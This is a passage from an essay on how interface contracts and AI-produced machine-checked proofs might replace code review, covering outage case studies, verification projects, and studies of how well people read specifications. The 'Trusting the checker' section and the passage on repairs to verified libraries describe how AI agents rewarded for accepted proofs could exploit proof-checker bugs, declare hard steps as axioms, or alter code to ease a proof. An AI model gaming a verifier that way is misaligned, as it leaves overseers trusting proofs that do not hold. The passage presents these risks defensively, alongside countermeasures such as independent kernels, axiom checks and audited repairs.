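In a metastable failure, a temporary problem overloads a system, and the system stays overloaded after the problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to a trigger, such as a surge in traffic, that causes the overload, and a "sustaining effect" that creates enough extra work to keep the system overloaded. The root cause is not a particular bug or broken machine.

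Retries are the most common sustaining effect. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second and users send 250. Each user's program waits one second for an answer, then abandons the request and sends a new one, up to three more times. The database answers requests in the order they arrive.

1. The database stops for five seconds. More than a thousand requests pile up.
2. The database returns to full speed, but the requests at the front of the queue are already more than a second old. It answers them after the programs that sent them have given up.
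3. Those programs have sent their requests again, and the new copies go to the back of the queue, where they also wait too long.
4. Every user request now produces four attempts. The database receives 250 × 4 = 1,000 requests a second and answers 300, so the queue keeps growing.

The database is healthy and busy, yet it produces nothing useful. The queue starts to shrink only when users send fewer than 75 requests a second, because four times that number must be below 300. Although the database could comfortably serve all the users, operators have to turn away 70% of them before the queue can shrink.

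Both modules satisfy an ordinary interface contract. The database eventually answers every request correctly, and the programs retry when an answer is late, which is normally good practice.

Operators accept this risk because running close to the limit is efficient. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database suddenly receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

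Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors and undetected bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. The outages lasted from 1.5 to 73.5 hours, most often 4 to 10. In over 55% of cases, operators recovered by shedding load, for example by dropping requests. The reports were often vague, so some of the 21 identifications are uncertain.

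Huang and colleagues describe one case, at Twitter, in more detail. During a test at peak load, requests piled up in a long-established service and filled its memory. The service then spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of unused memory, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the queue was still over 50% longer than before the peak, and the share of successful requests kept falling. The service recovered only after they restarted it. Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small Java program, in which a higher request rate or less memory made the failure easier to trigger.

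### Amazon's outage of October 2025

With two detailed reports from 2025, we can ask whether someone who read only the interfaces could have predicted a real outage. One report concerns DynamoDB, an Amazon database service that many other Amazon cloud services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns names into internet addresses.

Amazon's software updates this directory automatically. A component called the Planner produces plans that list the addresses to use. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that the others can continue if one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how they interfered with each other on 19 October:

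1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The faster Enactor, having finished, deleted all plans much older than its own. One of them was the plan that the slow Enactor had just put into use.
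5. DynamoDB's main address now had no entries, and the inconsistent state stopped every Enactor from repairing it. Engineers had to do so by hand.

Each Enactor followed the rules that AWS describes. But AWS calls the failure a defect in the DNS management system as a whole, which seems right because the design did not prevent the deletion of a plan still in use. Whether this was an interaction failure or an ordinary internal fault depends on whether we count each Enactor or the whole DNS system as a module.

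A reader could have foreseen the failure if the contracts had been detailed enough. Suppose the Enactor's contract had specified that the Enactor checks a plan's age once, before starting, and that its clean-up deletes plans by age alone. To prove that clean-up never deletes a plan in use, a reader would have had to show that a plan in use is never old. A single check at the start doesn't guarantee that, even if delays are usually short. But a typical interface would specify only that the Enactor "applies the latest plan", which would give a reader no reason to suspect a problem.

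DynamoDB recovered within three hours, by 2:40 a.m., but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers on Amazon's EC2 service until 1:50 p.m. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine and has to renew it every few minutes, using DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued further attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely fits Huang's description of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established recovery procedure, but they eventually cleared the queues by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the machines that ran the software.

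A reader could have learned from the interfaces that leases expire and that the software retries, but not whether a full recovery would finish before the timeouts. That depended on the number of machines and the speed of each renewal.

Later that morning, a health-check system tested new servers before their network settings had reached them. The checks failed although the servers were healthy, and the system that distributes traffic withdrew them. Like the zero in Google's quota system, a failed check had two possible meanings. AWS's support site was designed to bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

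### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that passes traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025 much of that traffic failed for about three hours. The account that Cloudflare (2025) published traces the outage to a change in database permissions:

1. Engineers gave database users permission to see descriptions of some underlying tables that they could already use indirectly.
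2. A query that built a list of "features" for Cloudflare's bot detector asked for a table's columns without saying which database it meant. It had always returned each column once, but after the change it also returned columns from the underlying tables.
3. The list grew to more than 200 features. The bot detector normally used about 60 and had reserved memory for at most 200.
4. The detector reached its limit and crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

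An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked many real people. The change reached the database gradually, and the software rebuilt the list every five minutes from whichever part of the database answered, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. The team initially suspected an attack.

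The interaction between modules only partly explains this failure. The database returned accurate results, but the query relied on behaviour that nobody had promised, a case of Hyrum's law. The detector's code also could only crash when given an oversized list. A Google outage in June 2025 involved a similar weakness. According to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, a policy with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and made a service crash repeatedly, because the service's code lacked suitable error handling.

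A reader of Cloudflare's interfaces could have foreseen half of the problem. If the detector's contract required at most 200 features and the list's contract set no maximum, a one-line check would have shown that the list could exceed the detector's limit. But the missing database name was inside the query, so neither contract would have shown it, and the engineers who changed the permissions would have had to search for every query that relied on the old behaviour. Among other improvements, Cloudflare plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, which amounts to checking the detector's precondition while the system runs.

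### AI-written changes in 2026

None of the best-documented outages of 2026 clearly shows an interaction failure in AI-written code. The closest case is a series of outages at Amazon's retail business in March, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal briefing note for a meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

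Even if Amazon's account is right, the case is a warning for interface checking, because the agent relied on an outdated description of a system instead of the system itself. An overseer who approves modules from their contracts runs the same risk if nobody keeps the contracts accurate.

In November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for US senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched patches for security flaws that AI had discovered. AI's reported role was to find the flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company and was commenting from outside the banks, told Forlini that "the person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". His comment fairly describes what an overseer misses by checking one module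 at a time.

A day-long Microsoft 365 outage the same month had a clearer cause. Microsoft (2026) blames a latent defect in Windows that made gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from Teams and the North American peak together produced that load, although the servers should have been able to handle all three at once. Woodruff (2026), citing Microsoft's preliminary report in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, writes that the defective code had been in use since July without harming anyone. When servers failed, the system moved their users to the remaining servers and overloaded those too, until over 80% had stopped responding. One module was faulty, so this was not an interaction failure, but the fault appeared only when the whole system was in an unusual state. Microsoft says AI agents were not involved.

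Two broader sources link AI-written code to failures but don't show whether the faults were inside modules or between them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, relays a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) records one case, which it attributes to AI-generated code and insufficient oversight. Woodruff expects unreviewed AI code to cause serious outages but concedes that nobody can yet show critics an example. The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that AI-written modules fit together well, since most companies never publish reports as detailed as those from AWS and Cloudflare.

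### Which failures a fuller contract would expose

Reviewers can find some of these failures by reading the contracts, once both sides have written down what they mean, but others appear only under a particular load, timing or configuration. The judgements below assume that someone reads each contract and compares it with the others.

| Mechanism | Example | Would a fuller contract expose it? | What makes it appear? |
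| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different ranges of values | HDFS's −1, Cloudflare's 200-feature limit | Yes | An unusual value or an oversized file |
| Different meanings for one value | Google's zero | Yes, if the contract defines the meaning | A missing measurement |
| Contradictory features | Call waiting and call forwarding | Yes | One event that activates both |
| Features that defeat a wider goal | The double payment | Only if someone states the goal | A particular sequence of events |
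| Unstated expectations about speed | Flink and YARN | Yes, if it covers delays and repeats | Large requests |
| Actions in an unexpected order | DynamoDB's Enactors | Yes, if it says when each check happens | An unusual delay |
| Lost or conflicting settings | Spark and Hive | Partly | A particular configuration |
| Self-sustaining overload | EC2's leases | Rarely | Heavy load after a disruption |

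Judging roughly from Tang's categories, 76 of the 120 failures (63%) mostly concern things that a contract could state, such as what a value means or which operations exist. These are the 61 data failures, the 13 misused operations and the 2 missing features. Another 30 (25%) involve configuration, and the remaining 14 are mixed.

The 63% is an upper estimate of what better contracts would have prevented, because someone would have had to think of the right clause, and the AT&T study found that missing requirements were especially likely to cause interface faults. Tang and colleagues say that comprehensive, machine-checkable specifications could address many of the failures, but warn that they take a lot of work to write. The sample also contains few failures that depend on load, because operators are unlikely to report poor capacity planning to a system's developers as a bug. Tang and colleagues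 found no metastable failures among the 120. Incident reports from running services would probably give a lower figure.

Configuration is difficult to cover because settings can be combined in so many ways. Spark's SQL component has more than 350 settings. Even 30 settings with two options each allow over a billion combinations, and a contract that is correct for one combination may be wrong for another. An overseer can realistically check only the configuration that the organisation plans to use, and has to check again when that configuration changes.

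A contract can expose some overloads if it includes numbers. Suppose the database in the retry example requires its callers to send no more than 300 requests a second in total, including retries. The callers can guarantee only that they will stay below 1,000, so the mismatch is obvious before anything runs. Allowing one retry instead of three would lower the maximum only to 500, but capping total retries at 50 a second would lower it to 300. However, the 300 limit comes from measuring one database on particular hardware with a particular mix of requests. If requests become slower to answer and the real capacity falls to 280, the contracts will still match, but the next five-second pause could again leave the database permanently overloaded.

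## Can machine-checked proofs at the interfaces replace reading the code?

Fuller contracts would expose many interaction failures, but only if the code behind each interface does what its contract specifies. A machine-checked proof can establish this, but until recently such proofs took too much work for ordinary software. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

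AI agents have changed that. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (December 2025) that he would much rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. By November 2026, agents had proved properties of more than a hundred open-source libraries and of the encryption in the Signal messaging app. An overseer who relies on such proofs instead of reading the code needs to know what the proofs assume.

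### What a proof checker does

Lean and Rocq are languages for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Each has a kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In the earlier example, the kernel would accept the four-step proof that module g's input is always at least 1, but reject any attempt to prove this from module f's weaker contract.

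Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so nobody needs to read the proof, and it doesn't matter who wrote it or how. Kleppmann points out that an AI model can safely produce nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

Somebody does need to read the statement. The seL4 team warns in Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated", which may not be what you meant. The statement belongs to the trusted base, which is everything a proof takes for granted. If the bank's transfer module had a machine-checked proof, its trusted base would include:

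- The transfer contract and every definition it uses.
- The model of the module's surroundings, such as the processor, the operating system and the network.
- Any unverified code that connects the module to the rest of the system, and the compiler if the proof is about source code.
- The proof checker and the computer it runs on.

If any of these is wrong, the proof can be valid and the program can still fail.

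A team can make the trusted base smaller. The 2009 proof of seL4 covered the kernel's C code, so anyone who relied on it also had to trust the compiler. The seL4 developers later extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the compiler from the trusted base. Their proof of confidentiality does not cover timing channels, which reveal secrets through how long an operation takes.

Proving something about a copy of a program makes the trusted base larger. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite in Lean functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, and prove theorems about the rewritten versions. The work produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of those bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory. But only tests, on tens of thousands of inputs, check that each Lean copy behaves like the original C code. If the two differ on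 an input that no test tried, a theorem about the copy may be false for the program people run.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on where verified software fails comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that coordinate by sending messages. The researchers examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs, by reading the code and specifications and testing the systems with misbehaving networks and file systems.

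They spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

One of the shim bugs was in Chapar, which keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Chapar promises causal consistency, which roughly means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. The researchers broke this promise with a single duplicated message:

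1. Client A stores "NA" under the name "key", then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B, on another server, reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
3. The network delivers A's first message to client C's server a second time.
4. C's server applies the old update again, so "key" goes back to "NA".
5. C reads "Reply" and then "NA", and so sees the answer without the request that prompted it.

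Before applying an update, each server checked that it had already applied everything the update depended on. An old update would pass that check. The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but the shim layer sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can duplicate or lose them. A lost message caused another of the 16 bugs, in which clients of the intended server never saw the update.

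In assume-guarantee terms, the verified part kept its guarantee as long as its assumption held, but nobody had shown that the surroundings met the assumption. The other shim bugs were similar. Verdi's server was written to receive each client request from the operating system in one piece, and crashed when a request arrived in two. A client could also hide a second command inside the name of a data item, which made Verdi's server return wrong values to later requests.

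Two of the tool bugs were more worrying because they could make the verifier accept incorrect programs. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a bank using a correctly verified IronFleet could still have taken a payment twice.

The proofs had removed protocol bugs, a difficult class that Fonseca and colleagues found to be common among the known bugs in mature but unverified distributed systems. The 16 bugs they found in the verified systems were in small places, usually only a few hundred lines of code. Their tests for these places detect 13 of the 16. An overseer of partly verified software should therefore read and test the code where the verified part meets the rest.

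Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are a small sample to generalise from. The study also focused on source code and specifications, so it may have missed problems elsewhere in the trusted base.

### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

The large projects of 2026 avoid the shim problem by proving facts about a whole compiled program. The proof then covers any connecting code inside the program, and the remaining assumptions are about the processor and the operating system.

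Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project that covered the most software, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Its specifications came from fuzzing, a way of testing in which a machine feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the random input to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned each harness into a theorem:

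1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. A tool combines that program with formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes. It generates the statement that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB.
3. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
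4. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library, the tool generates a new statement and Claude proves that instead.

The theorem rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, no matter how the modelled operating system responds. Some harnesses also test a property of the results, for example that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and their proofs establish that property too.

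The project covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try.

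An agent that is allowed to repair the code it has to verify could make the proof easier by removing whatever is hard to prove. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged and audited every change. Their proof may apply to a repaired version of the library rather than the original, so an overseer should read the repairs.

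The models also cover only single-threaded programs that include all their libraries in one file. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and link them differently.

### One order of calls

A more basic objection, from Lim and colleagues, is that a fuzz harness usually makes a single fixed series of calls. They wrote a small library to illustrate this, with functions to open a block of data, read the next part of it and close it. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof that this sequence never crashes would succeed.

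The library nevertheless has a serious bug. The read function should return no more data than is left, but it checks the request against the total size instead. Programs normally use such a library to read data in several steps. If the data are 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs from position 40 to position 80 and returns 16 bytes from memory that doesn't belong to the data.

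This example is artificial, but the real harnesses are also narrow. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries and found that on average the harnesses included 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5%. Even a harness that includes every function may call them in only one order.

One proposal is to replace the fuzz harness with a "verification harness", which treats its input as a list of functions to call. It skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as reading after closing. A proof that this harness never crashes, whatever its input, would cover every program that follows the rules. An AI workflow extracted the rules from code and documentation and wrote harnesses for 29 libraries. On average, the harnesses include 89.3% of a library's functions. Running them as ordinary tests also revealed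 new bugs.

Lim and colleagues have released these harnesses as a challenge for others to prove. They left out two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and mbed TLS, because each exposes more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that large. For very wide interfaces, the length of the specification may therefore limit verification more than the difficulty of the proof does.

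### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's project covered much less software but proved deeper properties. *AlphaProof Code*, the technical report by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), describes proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, for the type of processor found in most phones. The proofs cover the handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation.

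The proofs establish that the handshake keeps its key secret and that each side can be sure whom it is talking to. They also establish forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has broken in. Checking one run at a time cannot establish secrecy requirements like these.

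The report uses both of the usual approaches to cryptographic proof. Symbolic proofs normally treat encryption as unbreakable without the key. Computational proofs normally show that an attacker's chance of success is limited if certain mathematical problems are hard. Both kinds of proof assume that the basic encryption methods are strong.

People guided one AI agent as it wrote the specification in Lean. A team of other agents then worked on the proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the human-approved specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that this took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. The proofs are over three million lines long according to the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), and about 6.5 million according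 to the technical report. Only people check the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that the proofs depend on.

DeepMind also tested whether the method could detect real flaws by reintroducing two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence about the specification as well as the agents, because the altered versions would have satisfied a specification too weak to exclude those bugs. However, the test was small, and both bugs were already known.

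EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the verified program is a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of libsignal. A bug in group messaging, or in the app that displays the messages, could expose a conversation without contradicting any of the theorems.

### One Linux program from start to finish

Anthropic's models describe a simple processor, but most servers and desktop computers use the much more complicated x86. In October 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a complete x86 program under Linux. The project combined AI models with expert guidance. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says it began in mid-September, so it took about six weeks.

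Much of the difficulty came from glibc, the standard library that most Linux programs use. Before a simple program reaches its own first instruction, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the smaller library in Anthropic's project. It also uses different versions of common functions on different processors. On Zellic's test machine, the proof had to cover a 316-instruction version of the function that compares two pieces of text, which takes 14 instructions in the smaller library.

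Under the theorem, every run that reaches the program's main part ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or hang in glibc's start-up code, but the theorem restricts what the program can do before that, such as what it may print. The proof assumes that the processor is the same model as in Zellic's test machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Like Anthropic's method, the proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time.

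Proofs that rest on these assumptions do not cover many of the failures in the previous section. Proving that each program behaves correctly when nothing interferes with it could not have ruled out the clash between DynamoDB's Enactors or the overload of Amazon's EC2 software.

Leip expects the cost per program to fall, because other projects can use the same model of the processor and of Linux. The amount of reading per program would also fall, because thousands of organisations could rely on a single careful review of the model, and each would then have to read only the statements about its own programs.

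### Dividing a proof into parts

Anthropic's project produced a separate proof for each harness, covering everything in the compiled program. If two libraries include the same component, the agent has to deal with it twice. Reusing proofs of shared components is a future improvement. The project showed that AI can verify large compiled programs, but didn't test whether it can do so one interface at a time.

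Work on cryptographic libraries comes closer. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of AI-written proof, an average of about 25 lines per theorem. Proofs under 100 lines make up more than half of the total length, and only 14 proofs are longer than 500 lines. The average cost was a few dollars per line of code, though it varied a lot. At three dollars a line, verifying a 5,000-line module would cost $15,000, which is a lot for a shop's email module but little for a bank's payment system.

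An agent can also write the contracts between the parts. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, gave their system only the contracts for each library's public functions. The system wrote the internal specifications and proved that the existing code met them. One of the libraries was Curve25519-dalek, which Signal uses. Its developers' own earlier proof took three people five months.

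Machine-checked proofs could spare an overseer from reading even the interfaces. Suppose an agent divides a payment program into 200 modules, writes a contract for each, and proves that together the contracts guarantee "no payment is taken twice". The proof of this overall statement fails if an inner contract is too weak, and the proof about a module fails if its contract is stronger than the code satisfies. AI models have difficulty writing contracts that fit together, which the benchmark DafnyCOMP was designed to measure, but a bad inner contract can't lead to a false theorem. The overseer can therefore skip all 200 modules and their contracts and read only the overall statement and the definitions it uses.

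An overseer can safely skip the inner contracts only for properties that the overall statement covers. If that statement doesn't mention privacy, the inner contracts could allow a leak, and an overseer who skips them won't notice.

Lim and colleagues expect agents to need the same kind of division to prove the verification harnesses. In their small library, the key fact is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. An agent would prove that this is true after opening and that every permitted call keeps it true. It would then hold after any number of calls in any permitted order, so nobody would have to examine the sequences separately. The faulty read function moves the position to 80 in a block of 64 bytes, so the proof fails where the bug is. In a real library, the corresponding fact may involve complicated structures in memory, and the agent has to discover it before proving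 it.

### A theorem short enough to read

The statement of a useful theorem can be very short. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura describes how an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The main theorem, stated in three lines, is that for any data smaller than 1 GB and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original.

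A programmer can understand this in a minute without knowing how the compression works. It's also easy to see what it omits:

- The compressed data might be no smaller than the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem.
- Compression might produce a private format that no other program can read.
- Decompression might do anything with a damaged or malicious file, because the theorem covers only files that the compressor made.
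- Either operation might take a week.
- Data of 1 GB or more might come back wrong.

De Moura explains that the size limit is a by-product of how the AI constructed the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. The other omissions are decisions about what to guarantee. Other evidence covers some of them. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, which suggests that it uses the standard format. OpenNET reports that, in a separate project, Anthropic's model proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published description of the format. A proof that the program doesn't crash could cover malicious files. For a reasonably complete guarantee, an overseer would need several short theorems and would have to notice when one was missing.

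The theorem also depends on software outside the proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes fuzzed a Lean-verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The proof about zlib was still valid, but it relied on the runtime being correct. A proof about the whole compiled program would have to cover the runtime too, which is one reason Zellic and Anthropic work at that level.

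### Trusting the checker

Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, a flaw that can make the kernel accept a proof of something false, although Kleppmann called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a proof checker. De Moura published an account of the bug on 1 August. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who used such a bug to prove a contradiction could extend that proof into a "proof" that any program is correct.

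People who write proofs by hand are unlikely to exploit such a flaw by accident. AI agents are a greater concern, because training that rewards them for accepted proofs also rewards them for exploiting the checker. According to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

The main defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. Lean's developers (2026) argue that disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that neither kernel would catch alone. To get a false proof accepted, an agent would then need a flaw that every kernel shares. De Moura's essay describes kernels of a few thousand lines, short enough for an expert to read in full, and every project that uses Lean benefits from that reading.

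In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out how to judge AI-written Lean. One of his tests is whether the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The formal statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

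Buzzard found that published proofs often need this test. OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. Understanding what the theorem means in an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult definitions.

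Buzzard also tests whether the code compiles, because Lean hasn't checked the proof until it does. He tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, in case the code did something harmful, but ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. An overseer without such a machine has to trust whoever ran the check.

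Anthropic reports two further checks on the same proof. The first confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Without this check, an agent could declare the difficult part an axiom instead of proving it. In the second, a comparator tool confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in the Mathlib library. That statement already existed and experts had checked it, but for a bank's new payment system, somebody would first have to write and review the reference statement.

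A proof is better evidence that a formal statement is correct in mathematics than in software. Buzzard regards a proof as by far the best evidence that the statement about simple groups is correct, presumably because a misstated version would probably be false and so have no proof. A misstated software specification is often just weaker than the intended one, like Farchi's first transfer contract, and therefore easier to prove.

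### The reading that remains

To check the properties that a proved statement covers, an overseer doesn't have to read the proof, the inner contracts it depends on, or the code inside the modules. If the proof is about the compiled program, the overseer doesn't have to check the compiler either. The 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal, for example, would take more than ten working years to read at 300 lines an hour.

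Reading the 26,000 trusted lines would take 867 hours, or about five months of full-time work, at the slower rate of 30 lines an hour that we assumed for formal contracts. That is more than the 667 hours needed to read the interfaces of the imaginary million-line program. A deep proof about a small system can therefore leave more to read than a shallow check of a much larger one. But some of the trusted lines describe the processor, and later projects can reuse those without anyone rereading them.

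The proofs leave four things for the overseer to read:

- The overall statement and its definitions, since the checker cannot tell whether they express what people want.
- The places where verified code depends on anything outside the proof, since Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs there.
- Any changes that an agent made to the software so that a proof would succeed.
- The record of the check itself, including which axioms the proof used and which kernels accepted it.

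Properties that no theorem covers still need code review or testing. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the proved properties instead. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that an AI-driven proof run is very good at finding bugs but doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the bugs in Lean's runtime and IronFleet's specification support their argument.

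Partial proofs can still make the remaining review more efficient. The Ethereum Foundation notes that once agents or experts have proved some properties of a system, security reviewers can concentrate on the features the proofs leave out. If a bank has proved that transfers preserve the total balance and that only owners can debit their accounts, its reviewers can focus on retries, overload and the connection to other banks. They also have to judge whether the two proved statements mean what the bank intends, which people may not be good at.

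## Can people tell whether a specification says what they want?

If proofs and contracts replace code review, overseers will spend much of their time judging specifications. Researchers in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to specify software and prove that it meets its specification, often assume that people can do this well. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers claiming that people can easily interpret specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must be true and when. None had tested this on anyone other than the authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 participants.

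### Capture the flag

Participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification that the blue team's moves had to satisfy. To win, blue had to avoid the red players, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants then chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plans that meet the specification lose.

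Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers. On average, they got 45% right. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so always judging them valid would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognised a valid specification, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped there. An overseer could easily make the same mistake with Farchi's first transfer contract. It let users debit other people's accounts, but someone who imagined only a customer moving her own money would miss this.

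The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score slightly higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred the formulas translated into English, but the translation made no significant difference to accuracy, so the symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

An overseer at a bank might do better than these participants, most of whom had no relevant training and had just learned the game. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which years of experience with formal methods best predicted accuracy. But the participants' specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and specifications for real systems are usually much longer.

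### Misreading "always" and "until"

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied a more basic skill, understanding what a single formula means. The work began after a robotics researcher explaining linear temporal logic in a talk made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Linear temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic.

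The study first collected questions from 90 students, then gave the most revealing ones to three other groups. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Wrong answers when reading formulas | Wrong answers when writing formulas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

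If an AI system writes the specification, the overseer only has to read it, which is easier than writing it. But a contract may contain many formulas. If a researcher has a 15% chance of misreading each one, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of reading ten correctly is only about 20% (0.85¹⁰). This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary contracts, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already confused people.

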